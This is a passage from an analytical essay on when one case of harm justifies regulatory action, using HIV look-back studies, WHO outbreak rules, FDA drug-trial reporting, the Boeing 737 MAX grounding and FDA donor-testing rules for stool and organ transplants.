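A look-back investigation replaces some of this guesswork by searching for cases. Health departments and hospitals traced patients of other health workers with HIV, offered the patients tests and sent the results to CDC. *Risk of HIV Transmission from Healthcare Worker to Patient Is Very Small* (Pugliese, 1995) says that CDC had received reports on 64 workers by January 1995, not counting the Florida dentist. For 51 of these workers, test results were available for a total of 22,171 patients. Of these patients, 113 had HIV, and CDC linked none of their infections to the health workers.

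Some patients would have had HIV even if no health worker had infected anyone. CDC's *Investigations of Patients Who Have Been Treated by HIV-Infected Health-Care Workers*, an interim report from May 1992, put the national infection rate at about one person in 250. At that rate, 22,171 people would include about 89 with HIV. Some practices also served groups with much higher rates. Two of the dentists had treated prisoners, and 35 of the 962 prisoners with known results (3.6 per cent) were infected, compared with 8.6 per cent of men entering that prison system.

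*Results of Look-back Studies* (1998) reports follow-up results for 110 of the 113 infected patients. Sixty-two had established risk factors, 28 had been infected earlier, 15 had had other opportunities for exposure, such as multiple sex partners, and five had no identifiable risk. Laboratories did not compare most of these patients' viruses with the worker's. By March 1993, CDC had sequences from only 29 of the 92 infected patients known at the time, so a transmission from the worker could have gone undetected in a patient who had another risk factor.

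The results still show that the Florida practice was exceptional. Six of roughly 1,100 tested patients there had caught HIV from the dentist, about one in 180. At that rate, about 120 of the other workers' 22,171 tested patients would have caught the virus from them. The investigators found fewer infections than that from all sources combined. An authority that assumed the Florida rate applied generally would have badly overestimated the danger.

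However, Diel and colleagues found three probable transmissions outside Florida, from the French surgeon, a Spanish obstetrician and a nurse, each to a single patient.

### Testing CDC's earlier estimates

Before most of these results came in, CDC had estimated in its draft that the risk of infection in surgery was between one in 42,000 and one in 420,000 per operation, about six times the dental risk. It used the same multiplication as for dentists. CDC then multiplied the risks by the number of infected workers, the procedures they performed each year and seven years of practice. It concluded that surgeons had infected between 3 and 28 patients over the previous ten years and dentists between 10 and 100, or 13 to 128 in total.

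Mike and Ostrowsky accepted the method but thought the data were too sketchy to give actual numbers. The 32 per cent chance that an injury led to blood contact came from 88 injuries to surgeons in four hospitals. CDC used the same figure for dentists because nobody had measured it in dentistry. The estimates also left out clusters like the one in Florida, which are almost impossible to predict.

The look-backs fit these estimates but were too small to test them well. If each of the 22,171 patients had undergone one operation, CDC's highest estimate of surgical risk would predict about half an infection. If each had undergone ten dental procedures, its highest estimate of dental risk would predict slightly less than one, so finding none is unsurprising in either case. By the rule of three, investigators would need about 126,000 operations without a transmission to rule out a risk of one in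 42,000, and 1.26 million to rule out one in 420,000. CDC also did not know how many of the patients had undergone an invasive procedure.

### How the University of Chicago chose whom to test

Testing everyone is expensive and frightens many people who were never at risk. When a dentist at the University of Chicago's hospital reported having HIV, the hospital decided to start with the patients most likely to have been in contact with the dentist's blood. Arnow, Chou and colleagues (1993), in *Maintaining Confidentiality in a Look-Back Investigation*, describe how it ranked dental procedures by the likelihood that the dentist would be injured and bleed into the patient's mouth:

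| Category | Procedures |
|---|---|
| V (highest risk) | Oral surgery, such as extractions |
| IV | Gum treatment, including scaling and cleaning |
| III | Root canal work |
| II | Other work with a high-speed drill, needle or sharp instrument |
| I (lowest risk) | Work without a needle or sharp instrument |

Billing records listed 904 patients of the dentist or of trainees under the dentist's supervision. Staff found and read the dental records of 845. The dentist had personally performed a procedure in the top three categories on 102 of them. Using the bills alone, staff would have missed 35 of these patients. The hospital excluded 19 who already had HIV before treatment and added five whose dental records were missing but whose bills showed a procedure in those categories. That left 88 people to contact. Forty-one took a test at the hospital, all with negative results, and the hospital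 ended its search. It could have extended the search to the lower categories if it had found a transmission.

The ranking drew on studies of hepatitis B and on the first five Florida patients, all of whom had procedures in the top three categories. Patient I would have been harder to find. She had fillings (category II) and cleanings (category IV), but she did not remember whether the dentist or the hygienist had done the cleanings. If the hygienist did them, a search following the Chicago plan would have left her out of the first round.

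Forty-one negative tests are also weak evidence. The exact upper limit is 8.6 per cent, according to Diel and colleagues. Even if the Chicago dentist had been as likely to infect patients as the Florida dentist, there was about an 80 per cent chance that all 41 tests would be negative. Arnow and colleagues counted only 332 patients tested in the five published dental look-backs with negative results, including their own. They added that apparently none of those dentists and students had AIDS while treating patients, so their blood probably contained less virus than the Florida dentist's, and that all of them worked in teaching clinics, where hygiene was probably better.

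### Who took the tests

Calculating a risk from tested patients assumes that untested patients are similar. In most look-backs, patients chose whether to be tested. Those who already suspected an infection may have avoided testing, which would lower the estimated risk from the worker. Or they may have been the first to come forward, which would add infections from other sources and make the worker's role harder to judge. Investigators usually cannot tell which effect is larger.

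In an early investigation of an air force surgeon, the investigators had orders not to contact his patients, and only about 4 per cent took a test. A Nashville surgeon had operated on 2,160 people in the seven years before his AIDS diagnosis, and 616 of them took a test. The only positive result came from a man who injected drugs and might already have had HIV before the surgery. From the other 615 results, CDC estimated a risk of 0 to 0.5 per cent per operation, which agrees with the rule of three. But 264 of the surgeon's patients had died before investigators could test them, though reportedly none had died of AIDS.

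Testing too early can also miss infections. Most of the 76 patients tested after treatment by an English surgeon gave blood within 90 days of their operation, when an infected person may not yet have antibodies.

The pooled results have another selection problem, because CDC received them only from institutions that had chosen to notify patients. A hospital that knew its hygiene was poor might have been more willing to investigate, or less willing because it feared what it would find.

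Diel and colleagues reviewed 16 look-backs, some of which CDC had also counted. Of the 32,899 people exposed, 12,924 (39 per cent) took a test. To allow for the untested people, the reviewers assumed that each investigation had missed one infection among everyone exposed, and called this deliberately pessimistic. The assumption lowers the upper limit from 8.6 to 6.2 per cent for the Chicago hospital, and from 0.16 to 0.07 per cent for the largest study, which followed up patients of a French nurse. The limits fall because the calculation treats all the untested patients except one as uninfected, although nobody had checked whether they were.

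The second calculation assumes the missed infection was among the untested patients. The upper limits then range from about 0.1 to 41 per cent and are highest where very few people remained untested. Neither calculation can replace the missing tests, because an investigation that reached a third of the patients may have missed more than one infection.

The US Navy avoided most of these problems when it investigated three dentists with HIV. It identified their patients from a treatment database and looked up the patients' results in a central registry of HIV tests, which were compulsory for everyone on active duty, so the investigators did not have to contact anyone or rely on volunteers. They found no transmission.

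## Deciding whether one case is enough to act

After investigators have traced the cause of a harm and estimated how many more cases there may be, an authority has to decide whether to act, sometimes while it still knows of only one case. The decision is easier if rules already specify which events require a response. The international rules on disease outbreaks and the US rules on drug trials do this, and under both, a single case is sometimes enough to require one.

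### Disease outbreaks

WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* are binding rules on how states prepare for outbreaks and tell each other about them. Under Annex 2, a government must notify WHO of even one case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS, or human influenza caused by a new subtype. Officials do not have to judge whether such a case is serious or unusual, because the annex already classifies it that way.

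For any other event that might concern other countries, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

The government must notify WHO if at least two of the answers are yes. If fewer are, it does not have to notify WHO yet, but it should reassess the event when it learns more. Officials must always go through the questions for some diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola.

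If one patient falls ill with Ebola in a country that has never had a case, the event is unexpected, and its impact could be serious because the disease kills many of the people who catch it. Those two yes answers are enough to act. For one cholera patient in a country with thousands of cases a year, the answer to every question would probably be no.

The non-binding examples attached to the questions set a low bar. An event can count as serious even with few or no human cases, and as unusual if its cause is unknown. Enquiries from foreign officials or international media count towards a yes on the question about travel and trade restrictions. One patient with an unidentified infection might therefore meet the threshold once foreign journalists ask about it. That would be a poor reason to close a border, but meeting the threshold only requires the government to notify WHO. The Director-General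 decides separately whether the event is an international emergency, after hearing from a committee of experts.

National authorities should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. They have 24 hours after the assessment to notify WHO under the amended Article 6, which the Council of the EU reproduces.

The latest amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025 (Munoz Tellez, 2025, *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*). They kept the four diseases and the two-yes rule, and they now specifically list clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause among the events that officials must assess. The United States formally rejected the amendments. According to New Vision's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 11 of the 196 states party to the regulations did so and are still bound by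 earlier versions, which contain the same four questions.

### Drug trials

In US trials of experimental drugs, the sponsor, usually the company that runs the trial, must tell the FDA and every doctor testing the drug about any suspected reaction that is both serious and unexpected (eCFR, *IND safety reporting*, 21 CFR 312.32).

"Serious" covers death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability, birth defects and some other grave events. A reaction is "unexpected" if the brochure of known risks given to trial doctors does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For instance, if the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected.

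The sponsor also needs some evidence that the drug caused the event. How many cases this takes depends on how common the event is without the drug:

| Type of event | Example | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon and strongly associated with drugs | Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction | A single case |
| Uncommon in the people taking the drug, but not usually associated with drugs | Tendon rupture | One or more cases |
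| Common in the trial's patients anyway | A known complication of the disease under study | A comparison showing more cases with the drug than in a control group |

Draft FDA guidance similarly separates events that need an analysis of the combined data from events that do not.

A single death can meet the threshold even in a trial where many patients die. If the trial measures deaths from all causes, the sponsor normally reports them as the trial's plan specifies. But if one patient dies of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and there is evidence that the drug caused it, the sponsor must report that death separately.

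The rule sets two reporting deadlines. For most reactions, the sponsor must report within 15 calendar days after determining that the information qualifies. For an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, it must report within seven calendar days after first receiving the information. Suppose a sponsor hears on 1 March that a patient was hospitalised with a ruptured tendon, and decides on 20 March that the drug may be responsible. Its report is due by 4 April. If the reaction had killed the patient, the report would have been due by 8 March.

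The 15-day deadline therefore gives a slow sponsor more time, although the rule also requires sponsors to review safety information promptly. FDA's summary, *IND Application Reporting Safety Reports*, counts the 15 days from first receipt. That would remove the extra time, but the regulation is the binding text.

The threshold also changes after the first case. One case is enough to reveal a new risk, but once the sponsor has added the reaction to the brochure, another case of the same severity is no longer unexpected. The sponsor must then report any clinically important increase in the rate, which usually takes several cases to show.

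### Rare and common illnesses

Under both rules, a single case is enough mainly when almost nobody would have the illness otherwise. Smallpox no longer circulates anywhere, so chance cannot explain a new case. In a trial, suppose 2,000 people take a drug for a year. If an illness normally strikes one person in a million each year, the expected number of cases by chance is 0.002, and the probability of seeing even one is about 0.2 per cent. If heart attacks normally strike one person in 100 each year, the sponsor should expect 20 by chance, so a single heart attack is no evidence against the drug.

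A low background rate is less convincing if nobody said beforehand which illness to look for. If the sponsor watches for 500 different illnesses, each as rare as one in a million, it should expect one coincidental case on average, and the probability of at least one is about 63 per cent. This is probably why the rule accepts a single case most readily for illnesses that drugs are already known to cause, and leaves more room for judgement about a ruptured tendon.

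Legislators can write thresholds for AI in advance too, as California has done, but without a baseline to guide them.

### Comparing delay with action

Annex 2 and the drug-trial rule specify only when somebody must report. They don't specify when an authority should suspend a product or rewrite a testing rule, and most such decisions have no set threshold. The authority can instead compare the harm it expects during a delay with the drawbacks of acting.

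Let p be the probability that the product is dangerous, h the number of harms it causes each month if it is, and t the length of the delay in months. The expected harm from waiting is p × h × t. Let c be the loss from acting for the same period, measured in the same units. Acting is better when p × h × t is greater than c, which means when p is greater than c/(h × t).

The hypothetical device in the Bayesian example kills either one patient in 1,000 or one in a million. After the first death, a worried official puts the probability of the higher rate at 79 per cent, while a sceptical colleague, who started from a lower prior, puts it at 27 per cent. Hospitals use the device 500 times a month, and a study that could show which rate is correct will take six months.

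During those six months, 3,000 patients will receive the device. At the higher rate three of them will die, and at the lower rate almost certainly none will. If the device is suspended, patients will go back to an older treatment that kills one in 2,000, or 1.5 people over the six months. Suspension is therefore expected to save lives only if the probability of the higher rate is above 1.5/3, or 50 per cent, so the worried official should suspend the device and the sceptical one should not.

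Now suppose hospitals could keep using the device but monitor each patient overnight, which would prevent 60 per cent of the deaths the device causes. The table gives the expected deaths for each choice.

| Choice for the next six months | Worried official (79%) | Sceptical official (27%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Suspend the device | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Continue with overnight monitoring | 0.9 | 0.3 |

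Both officials should choose monitoring if it is inexpensive, because they can agree on an interim measure even when the evidence does not settle their disagreement. In 2019, the FDA similarly kept stool transplants available but required extra tests of donors.

But if monitoring prevented less than about 37 per cent of the deaths, the worried official should still prefer a suspension. Authorities usually adopt interim measures before anyone has tested them under real conditions, so the measure's effectiveness may be the most uncertain number in the calculation.

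The table includes only deaths. A real authority also has to weigh money, inconvenience and milder injuries, and people may disagree about how many cancelled treatments are as bad as one death. They can use the formula to identify what they disagree about, but not to settle it.

### Reversibility and review dates

Unlike a death, a suspension can be reversed. If the study clears the device after two months and the authority then lifts the suspension, the suspension will have caused 0.5 expected deaths instead of 1.5. This makes an early suspension more attractive than it appears in the six-month comparison, since the authority does not have to commit to the full period.

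Some suspensions are hard to reverse in practice. A small manufacturer may go bankrupt during the suspension, and frightened patients may refuse the product even after the authority has cleared it. Waiting can also be hard to reverse, because if hospitals throw out the older equipment while the authority deliberates, a later suspension will leave patients with no treatment.

Suspending a product also cuts off evidence about it. Further harmless uses would lower the worried official's belief in the higher rate, but if hospitals stop using the device, that belief will stay at 79 per cent unless somebody learns more in another way. Continued use is a grim way to collect evidence because patients bear the risk, but an authority that suspends a product should make sure a study is under way to replace the evidence lost.

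That study is also the best guide to a review date, the day on which the measure lapses unless the authority renews it. If the date falls before the results are due, officials will have nothing new to consider. Without a date, a measure meant to last a few weeks may stay in place for years because nobody has to defend it. The International Health Regulations provide for this kind of review through an emergency committee, which advises on extending and ending temporary recommendations as well as issuing them.

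### The Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing another 157. Between the two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, had to decide whether one crash was enough to ground it.

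The FAA soon knew roughly what had gone wrong. A faulty sensor had falsely indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and a program called MCAS had responded by pushing the nose down. On 7 November, according to FlightGlobal, the FAA issued an emergency directive to remind pilots what to do if the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch began to move on its own. The FAA had also decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS, but it let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

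On 3 December, FAA staff estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged, even with the directive in place. The *Final Committee Report*, published by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority, says they projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The report puts that life at 30 years, which means about one crash every two years. Good Morning America puts it at about 45 years, or about one crash every three years. FAA staff expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

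The forecast of 15 crashes greatly overstates the danger of waiting for the fix, because most of the 4,800 aircraft it covers did not exist yet. Only 387 were in service by March 2019. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years and 15 of them crash, there is one crash for every 9,600 aircraft-years. In eight months, 387 aircraft fly for a combined 258 years, which gives about a 3 per cent chance of a crash before the fix and about five expected deaths. The chance could easily be twice as high, since the fleet would take years to reach its full size and so would fly fewer years in total than this calculation assumes.

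The estimate also depends on the FAA's assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If ten crews in 100 failed instead of one, the expected number of crashes would be ten times higher, and the chance of at least one crash before July would rise to roughly one in four.

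There were reasons to doubt that 99 per cent of crews would handle the fault. A pilot had reportedly saved the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, so one of the first two crews known to have faced the fault had failed. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is 2 per cent. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the FAA would probably not have heard of the fault if nobody had crashed, and neither crew had seen the directive. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

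Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, which put more people at risk. Halting deliveries until the new software was ready might have been a useful middle course, though it would not have protected people flying on the aircraft already in service. In February 2019, less than a month before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, described the Lion Air crash to two congressmen as a "one-off".

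Even then the FAA did not ground the aircraft immediately. On 11 March it told foreign authorities that it had no data on which to act. By 12 March China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft, but that evening the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, said he saw no basis for doing the same. The FAA issued its grounding order on 13 March (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2022).

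### Whether the FAA should have acted sooner

Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the FAA had "rolled the dice on the safety of the traveling public", as quoted in Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). His side's argument rests partly on what the FAA knew at the time. By December 2018 the FAA knew MCAS had played a part in the crash, and its own staff expected more crashes. It was relying on pilots to prevent them while Boeing added planes to the fleet. Grounding the planes would have cost Boeing and the airlines a great deal of money, but the FAA could have lifted the order once the software was safe.

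The FAA answered that the December analysis had validated its decision to issue the directive. Stephen Dickson, administrator by the time of the hearings, defended the decision not to ground the aircraft, saying the agency had believed the directive was sufficient, Aerospace America reported. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process for assessing risk after an accident, according to HSToday.

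Following the process helps little if a central number in it is wrong. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* quotes the inspector general's finding that the FAA "lacks quantifiable human factors data", such as data on how pilots react in abnormal situations. The FAA had not updated its guidance on these assessments for more than a decade. According to FLYING, a National Academy of Sciences report ordered by Congress also said that the method lacked public visibility. Outsiders therefore had little chance to question the 99 per cent figure before the second crash.

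The FAA could have tested its assumption by putting a range of airline pilots in a simulator and triggering the fault without warning. This would have cost little compared with a grounding, and a bad result would have shown within weeks that the directive was not enough. Simulator sessions were scheduled for 13 March 2019, but they were meant to evaluate Boeing's proposed training for the revised software.

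Elwell, Bahrami and Dickson all defended waiting for better evidence. Dickson called the FAA a "data-driven organization" and told the committee that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash in December 2018. He later acknowledged in writing that the FAA had known about the faulty sensor and how MCAS responded, which weakens this defence considerably. Bahrami argued that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them in many other emergencies. If every fault that needs a correct crew response justified a grounding, few types of aircraft could fly.

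The argument for waiting is stronger for the three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The FAA received preliminary flight data on 11 March, but according to the inspector general the data were not detailed enough to compare with the Lion Air flight. Early information about the aircraft's configuration also suggested that MCAS, which works only when the wing flaps are up, might not have been involved. On 13 March Boeing showed Bahrami the two flight tracks overlaid and told him that a part from the wreckage indicated that the flaps had been up. The FAA grounded the aircraft the same day. An authority that acts on the first resemblance between two accidents will sometimes ground a sound aircraft, and in this case the missing evidence took only three days to arrive.

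Foreign authorities did not wait to ground the aircraft, and they had good reason. Under the FAA's own forecast, the chance of another MCAS crash so soon was only about 1 per cent, so the second crash suggested either a coincidence or a forecast that was far too low. If the aircraft kept crashing at the rate of one every four and a half months, three more days of flying by the whole fleet would carry about a 2 per cent risk of another crash. That is close to the risk the FAA had apparently accepted for eight months of flying. Grounding the fleet for three days and then releasing it would have caused embarrassment and expense, but no deaths.

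Even so, the delay in March probably mattered less than the four months before it, when the FAA had time to check how pilots would respond. Investigations after the grounding identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the two accidents, so Dickson was right that in December 2018 the FAA did not fully understand the Lion Air crash. But without that understanding, the FAA also could not be very sure that a reminder to pilots would prevent another crash.

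## Changing the testing rule

In June 2019 the FDA changed its testing rule for stool transplants after two patients fell ill and one died. In a stool transplant, doctors give a patient processed stool from a healthy donor, in capsules or through a colonoscope, to restore normal gut bacteria. They mostly use it to treat infection with *Clostridioides difficile* (C. difficile), a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and often comes back after antibiotics.

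### Two infections from one donor

Doctors and patients learned of the cases on 13 June from the FDA's *Important Safety Alert Regarding Use of Fecal Microbiota for Transplantation* (2019). Both patients had weak immune systems and developed infections after receiving stool from the same donor. The infections were caused by *E. coli* bacteria that produce extended-spectrum beta-lactamase (ESBL), an enzyme that makes many antibiotics useless. Nobody had tested the donor's stool for such bacteria.

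The patients' doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital published the details in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 30 October. According to CIDRAP's *Paper details patient death tied to fecal transplant*, the first patient was a 69-year-old man with cirrhosis who was taking part in a trial of stool capsules for a brain disorder caused by liver disease. His infection appeared 17 days after treatment, and he recovered after doctors switched him to a stronger antibiotic.

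The second patient, aged 73, had a bone marrow disease and took the capsules in a separate trial, before and after a transplant of blood-forming stem cells. He fell ill eight days after his last dose. By then he had no measurable neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria (Deresinski, 2019, *Fatal Bacteremia Due to Fecal Microbiota Transplantation*). He died two days later.

The hospital could trace the source because it had kept frozen samples. Stool taken from both patients before the transplant contained no ESBL-producing bacteria, but all three lots of the donor's capsules did, according to Notify Library's *Drug-Resistant E. coli Bacteremia Transmitted by Fecal Microbiota Transplant*. The patients' earlier stool samples make it unlikely that either already carried the strain. The genomes of the bacteria in the patients' blood and the donor's stool differed by at most one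 letter.

The hospital also carried out a small look-back investigation of the donor's capsules, which had gone to 22 people. *Drug-Resistant E. coli Bacteremia Transmitted by Fecal Microbiota Transplant* reports that ESBL-producing bacteria grew in stool from five of 12 recipients tested in the trials, and from four of seven tested after treatment for C. difficile. Some of these recipients may have picked up the bacteria elsewhere. Apart from the first two patients, none developed an infection.

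### Why nobody had tested the capsules

The FDA had warned years earlier, in July 2013, that stool transplants might expose patients to drug-resistant bacteria, according to CIDRAP's *FDA issues alert after fecal microbiota transplant death*. That same month, it decided to let doctors use donor stool to treat stubborn C. difficile infections without the application normally required for an experimental treatment. Doctors had to tell patients that the treatment was experimental and discuss its risks, but telling patients about a risk does not make them less likely to catch an infection from the stool.

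A suitable test was also available. OpenBiome, the largest stool bank in the United States, was already screening for ESBL-producing bacteria. Harvard Health's *New donor screening protocols for clinical trials involving fecal microbiota transplantation* notes that all major stool banks had screened for drug-resistant bacteria well before the two infections. Massachusetts General had tested its donor for C. difficile and for some resistant bacteria. It added an ESBL test in January 2019, after the FDA reviewed another of its trials.

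By then the contaminated capsules, which the hospital had made in November 2018, were already in the freezer. The hospital did not go back and test them before giving them to the two patients in the spring. "We were not directed by regulators to test stored materials," the doctors wrote, according to CIDRAP. They added that nobody had told them to apply the new criteria to other trials either.

The hospital could have tested its own capsules without being told to, though. The FDA could also have checked whether other trials had the same gap. A laboratory test of capsules stored for a few months would probably have prevented the death.

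The good safety record of stool transplants may explain why neither hurried. OpenBiome had shipped more than 50,000 treatments since 2013 without a reported serious adverse event linked to the material. But most experience with the transplants came from people with C. difficile. The two patients at Massachusetts General had other diseases, both of which made a bloodstream infection more likely. The look-back also suggests that the same capsules could kill one patient and leave another unharmed. When doctors start giving a product to weaker patients, its earlier safety record is poor evidence that the old tests are still sufficient.

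Majdi Osman, OpenBiome's chief medical officer, told CIDRAP that blood banks had clear guidelines, but stool banks and hospitals that collected their own stool had no universal ones. Whether a patient received tested stool therefore depended on the supplier.

### What the FDA required

The FDA sent its new requirements to everyone running a trial of stool transplants, and published them for other users on 18 June in FDA's *Fecal Microbiota for Transplantation* (2019). Trial sponsors had until 15 July to comply:

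1. They had to ask donors about risk factors for carrying drug-resistant bacteria, and turn away people at higher risk. The FDA's examples were health workers, people who had recently been in hospital or left long-term care, regular patients of outpatient clinics, and people who had recently travelled for medical treatment.
2. They had to test donor stool for at least four groups of resistant bacteria: ESBL producers, carbapenem-resistant gut bacteria, vancomycin-resistant enterococci and MRSA.
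3. They had to quarantine stored stool until the donor had passed the new screening and the stool itself had tested negative.
4. They had to tell new trial participants about the risk of catching resistant bacteria and becoming seriously ill, and about the tests meant to prevent it.

The questions would probably not have stopped the two infections, since the donor had no known risk factors. The laboratory test would have stopped them only if combined with the third requirement, because testing only new donations would have left the November capsules in use.

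The FDA also had to decide how often to test donors. The review *Fecal microbiota transplantation* cites a donor programme in which a quarter of active donors carried drug-resistant bacteria at some point while taking part. A single test on joining would therefore miss many carriers. The FDA allowed sponsors to test a donor before and after a series of donations, with no more than 60 days between the tests, if they quarantined the stool until the second result was negative.

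Suppose a donor tests negative on 1 March, donates until late April and tests positive on 28 April. The stool bank then has to throw out every donation made between the two tests, including those from before the donor picked up the bacteria. A donor who picked up the bacteria in March and cleared them by April would pass both tests. But the rule catches most of what a single test would miss, and the bank doesn't have to test every donation.

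The FDA halted several trials until the investigators showed they were screening stool properly, but it let treatment for C. difficile continue, with good reason. ACP Gastroenterology's *C. diff-related bloodstream infection seen less often with FMT vs. antibiotics* (2019) describes an Italian study, published that November, of patients with recurrent C. difficile. Five of the 109 patients who received stool transplants developed bloodstream infections, compared with 40 of the 181 who received antibiotics. Among 57 similar patients from each group, the risk was 23 percentage points lower with a stool transplant.

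The study came from one hospital, and the matched groups still differed in several ways. But even if the treatment accounts for only a small part of the difference in bloodstream infections, a ban would probably have caused more of them among C. difficile patients than it prevented.

### More bacteria and approved products

In March 2020 the FDA warned of more infections after stool transplants, this time from EPEC and STEC, two types of *E. coli* that cause intestinal disease. It suspected that the bacteria came from the products of OpenBiome, a stool bank that already tested for resistant bacteria and had an excellent record.

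In 2019 the FDA extended testing beyond the bacteria that had infected the first two patients, but only to other bacteria that resist antibiotics. EPEC and STEC are dangerous for other reasons. An authority that widens a rule after one case has to guess which future harms will resemble it. The FDA's guess, drug resistance, was reasonable but too narrow. Testing instead for everything that could plausibly cause disease would mean rejecting more donors and spending more on tests for infections that may never occur.

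The FDA's *Information Pertaining to Additional Safety Protections Regarding Use of Fecal Microbiota* (2020) then required genetic tests for both types, again with tests at most 60 days apart and untested stock quarantined. It also stated that these protections applied to doctors treating C. difficile outside trials. In 2019 the FDA had sent its requirements directly only to the people running trials.

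Both sets of requirements covered experimental use. The FDA approved the first stool-based product, Rebyota, in November 2022, and capsules called Vowst in April 2023. The FDA reviews donor screening as part of an approved product's manufacturing process, so it can enforce the screening through the manufacturer's licence.

### Choosing the test and its timing

A stool bank can freeze donations while it waits for a second test result, but transplant teams have much less time with an organ. They therefore depend more on choosing the right test and doing it at the right time. In three cases, the donor had tested negative for the infection in question. After two of these cases, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national transplant policy in the United States, required new tests.

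| Case | Test that was negative | Test added or proposed | Timing | Who made it binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV from a living kidney donor, 2009 | Antibody test 79 days before surgery | Repeat antibody test and a test for the virus's genetic material | CDC advised no more than 7 days before donation; OPTN later allowed up to 28 | OPTN |
| SARS-CoV-2 from a lung donor, 2020 | Nose swab within 48 hours of removing the lungs | Test of a sample from deep in the lungs | Result before the transplant | OPTN, from May 2021 |
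| Porcine cytomegalovirus in a pig heart, 2022 | Repeated nose swabs of the pig | Antibody test | Before the transplant | Nobody at first; the transplant team recommended it |

A kidney donor was healthy when a New York hospital first examined him, but he caught HIV before the operation. *HIV Transmitted from a Living Organ Donor* (Bernard, Eavey and colleagues, 2011) reports that tests of his frozen blood cells found no virus in a sample taken 57 days before surgery but found HIV genes in one taken 11 days before. The recipient learned of the infection only a year after the operation, when he or she had developed a severe fungal infection. This was the first documented HIV transmission from a living organ donor in the United States since HIV screening began in 1985. No national rule then specified how or when to test living donors for HIV.

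Antibodies to HIV take three to eight weeks to become detectable, while a genetic test can find the virus after eight to ten days. If a donor catches HIV 30 days before surgery, an antibody test a week before the operation may still be negative, but a genetic test should be positive. If he catches it five days before surgery, after the tests are done, both will miss it. For this reason, Bernard and colleagues also recommended counselling donors about avoiding infection and telling recipients that some risk remains.

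OPTN's 28-day limit is much looser than the seven days CDC recommended. It gives hospitals more time to repeat a doubtful test or reschedule an operation. But it might not have prevented this infection, because nobody knows whether the donor already had detectable virus 28 days before surgery. A test result applies to the donor on the day of the sample, just as an AI evaluation applies to the model before any later training.

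The lung donor's test was recent enough, but it used a swab from her nose and missed the SARS-CoV-2 in her lungs. She had died after a car accident, and her family knew of no fever or cough. Kaul, Valesano and colleagues report in *Donor to Recipient Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 by Lung Transplantation* that the recipient fell seriously ill three days after the operation. A swab from the recipient's nose was also negative, but fluid from her lungs was positive. The team then tested fluid taken from the donor's lungs when surgeons removed them, and found the virus there too.

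The recipient died 61 days after the transplant, and one of the surgeons caught COVID-19. Because both donor and recipient had tested negative, hospital policy did not require staff to wear high-filtration masks and eye protection. Virus samples from the donor and recipient had identical genetic sequences, and the surgeon's differed from them at one position.

Two professional societies already recommended testing the lungs of potential lung donors where this was safe and feasible. Kaul and colleagues suggest that hospitals might not have done so partly because few laboratories had validated their tests on lung fluid and waiting for a result could delay removing the organs. At the time, OPTN did not require donors to be tested for the virus. Its later rule made testing mandatory for lungs, where the danger was clearest, but left surgeons more freedom with other organs.

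Testing the pig closer to the operation would probably not have helped. Porcine cytomegalovirus can lie dormant in an animal's tissues, and university officials quoted in Relias Media's *Need a Pig Heart?* said the tests could detect only active infections. *Compassionate Use of Genetically Engineered Pig Cardiac Xenotransplantation in a Human* (Mohiuddin, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that later testing found antibodies against the virus in the pig's blood and that a more sensitive genetic test found tiny amounts of viral DNA in its spleen. Antibodies can reveal a dormant infection because an animal may keep producing them after the active infection is over.

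This is also the weakest of the three cases as evidence of harm. The heart worked well for 47 days before it began to fail, and the patient died on day 60. Mohiuddin and colleagues could not establish why the heart failed. The virus, the patient's immune system or the antibodies in a treatment he received may have damaged it. They still recommended antibody testing. This seems right, because a breeder can replace an infected pig and the extra test is cheap compared with the operation. The recommendation is not binding, but the FDA has to authorise experimental transplants of this kind and can make the test a condition.

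### Why rabies stayed outside routine testing

In December 2024 a Michigan man received a kidney from an Idaho donor, and he died of rabies 51 days later. *Human-to-Human Rabies Transmission via Solid Organ Transplantation*, by Earnest, Carter and colleagues, traces the infection to a skunk that scratched the donor's shin about six weeks before the donor died. Before going to hospital, the donor was confused, hallucinated and had trouble swallowing. Hospital staff did not know about the scratch at first and attributed these symptoms to his existing illnesses.

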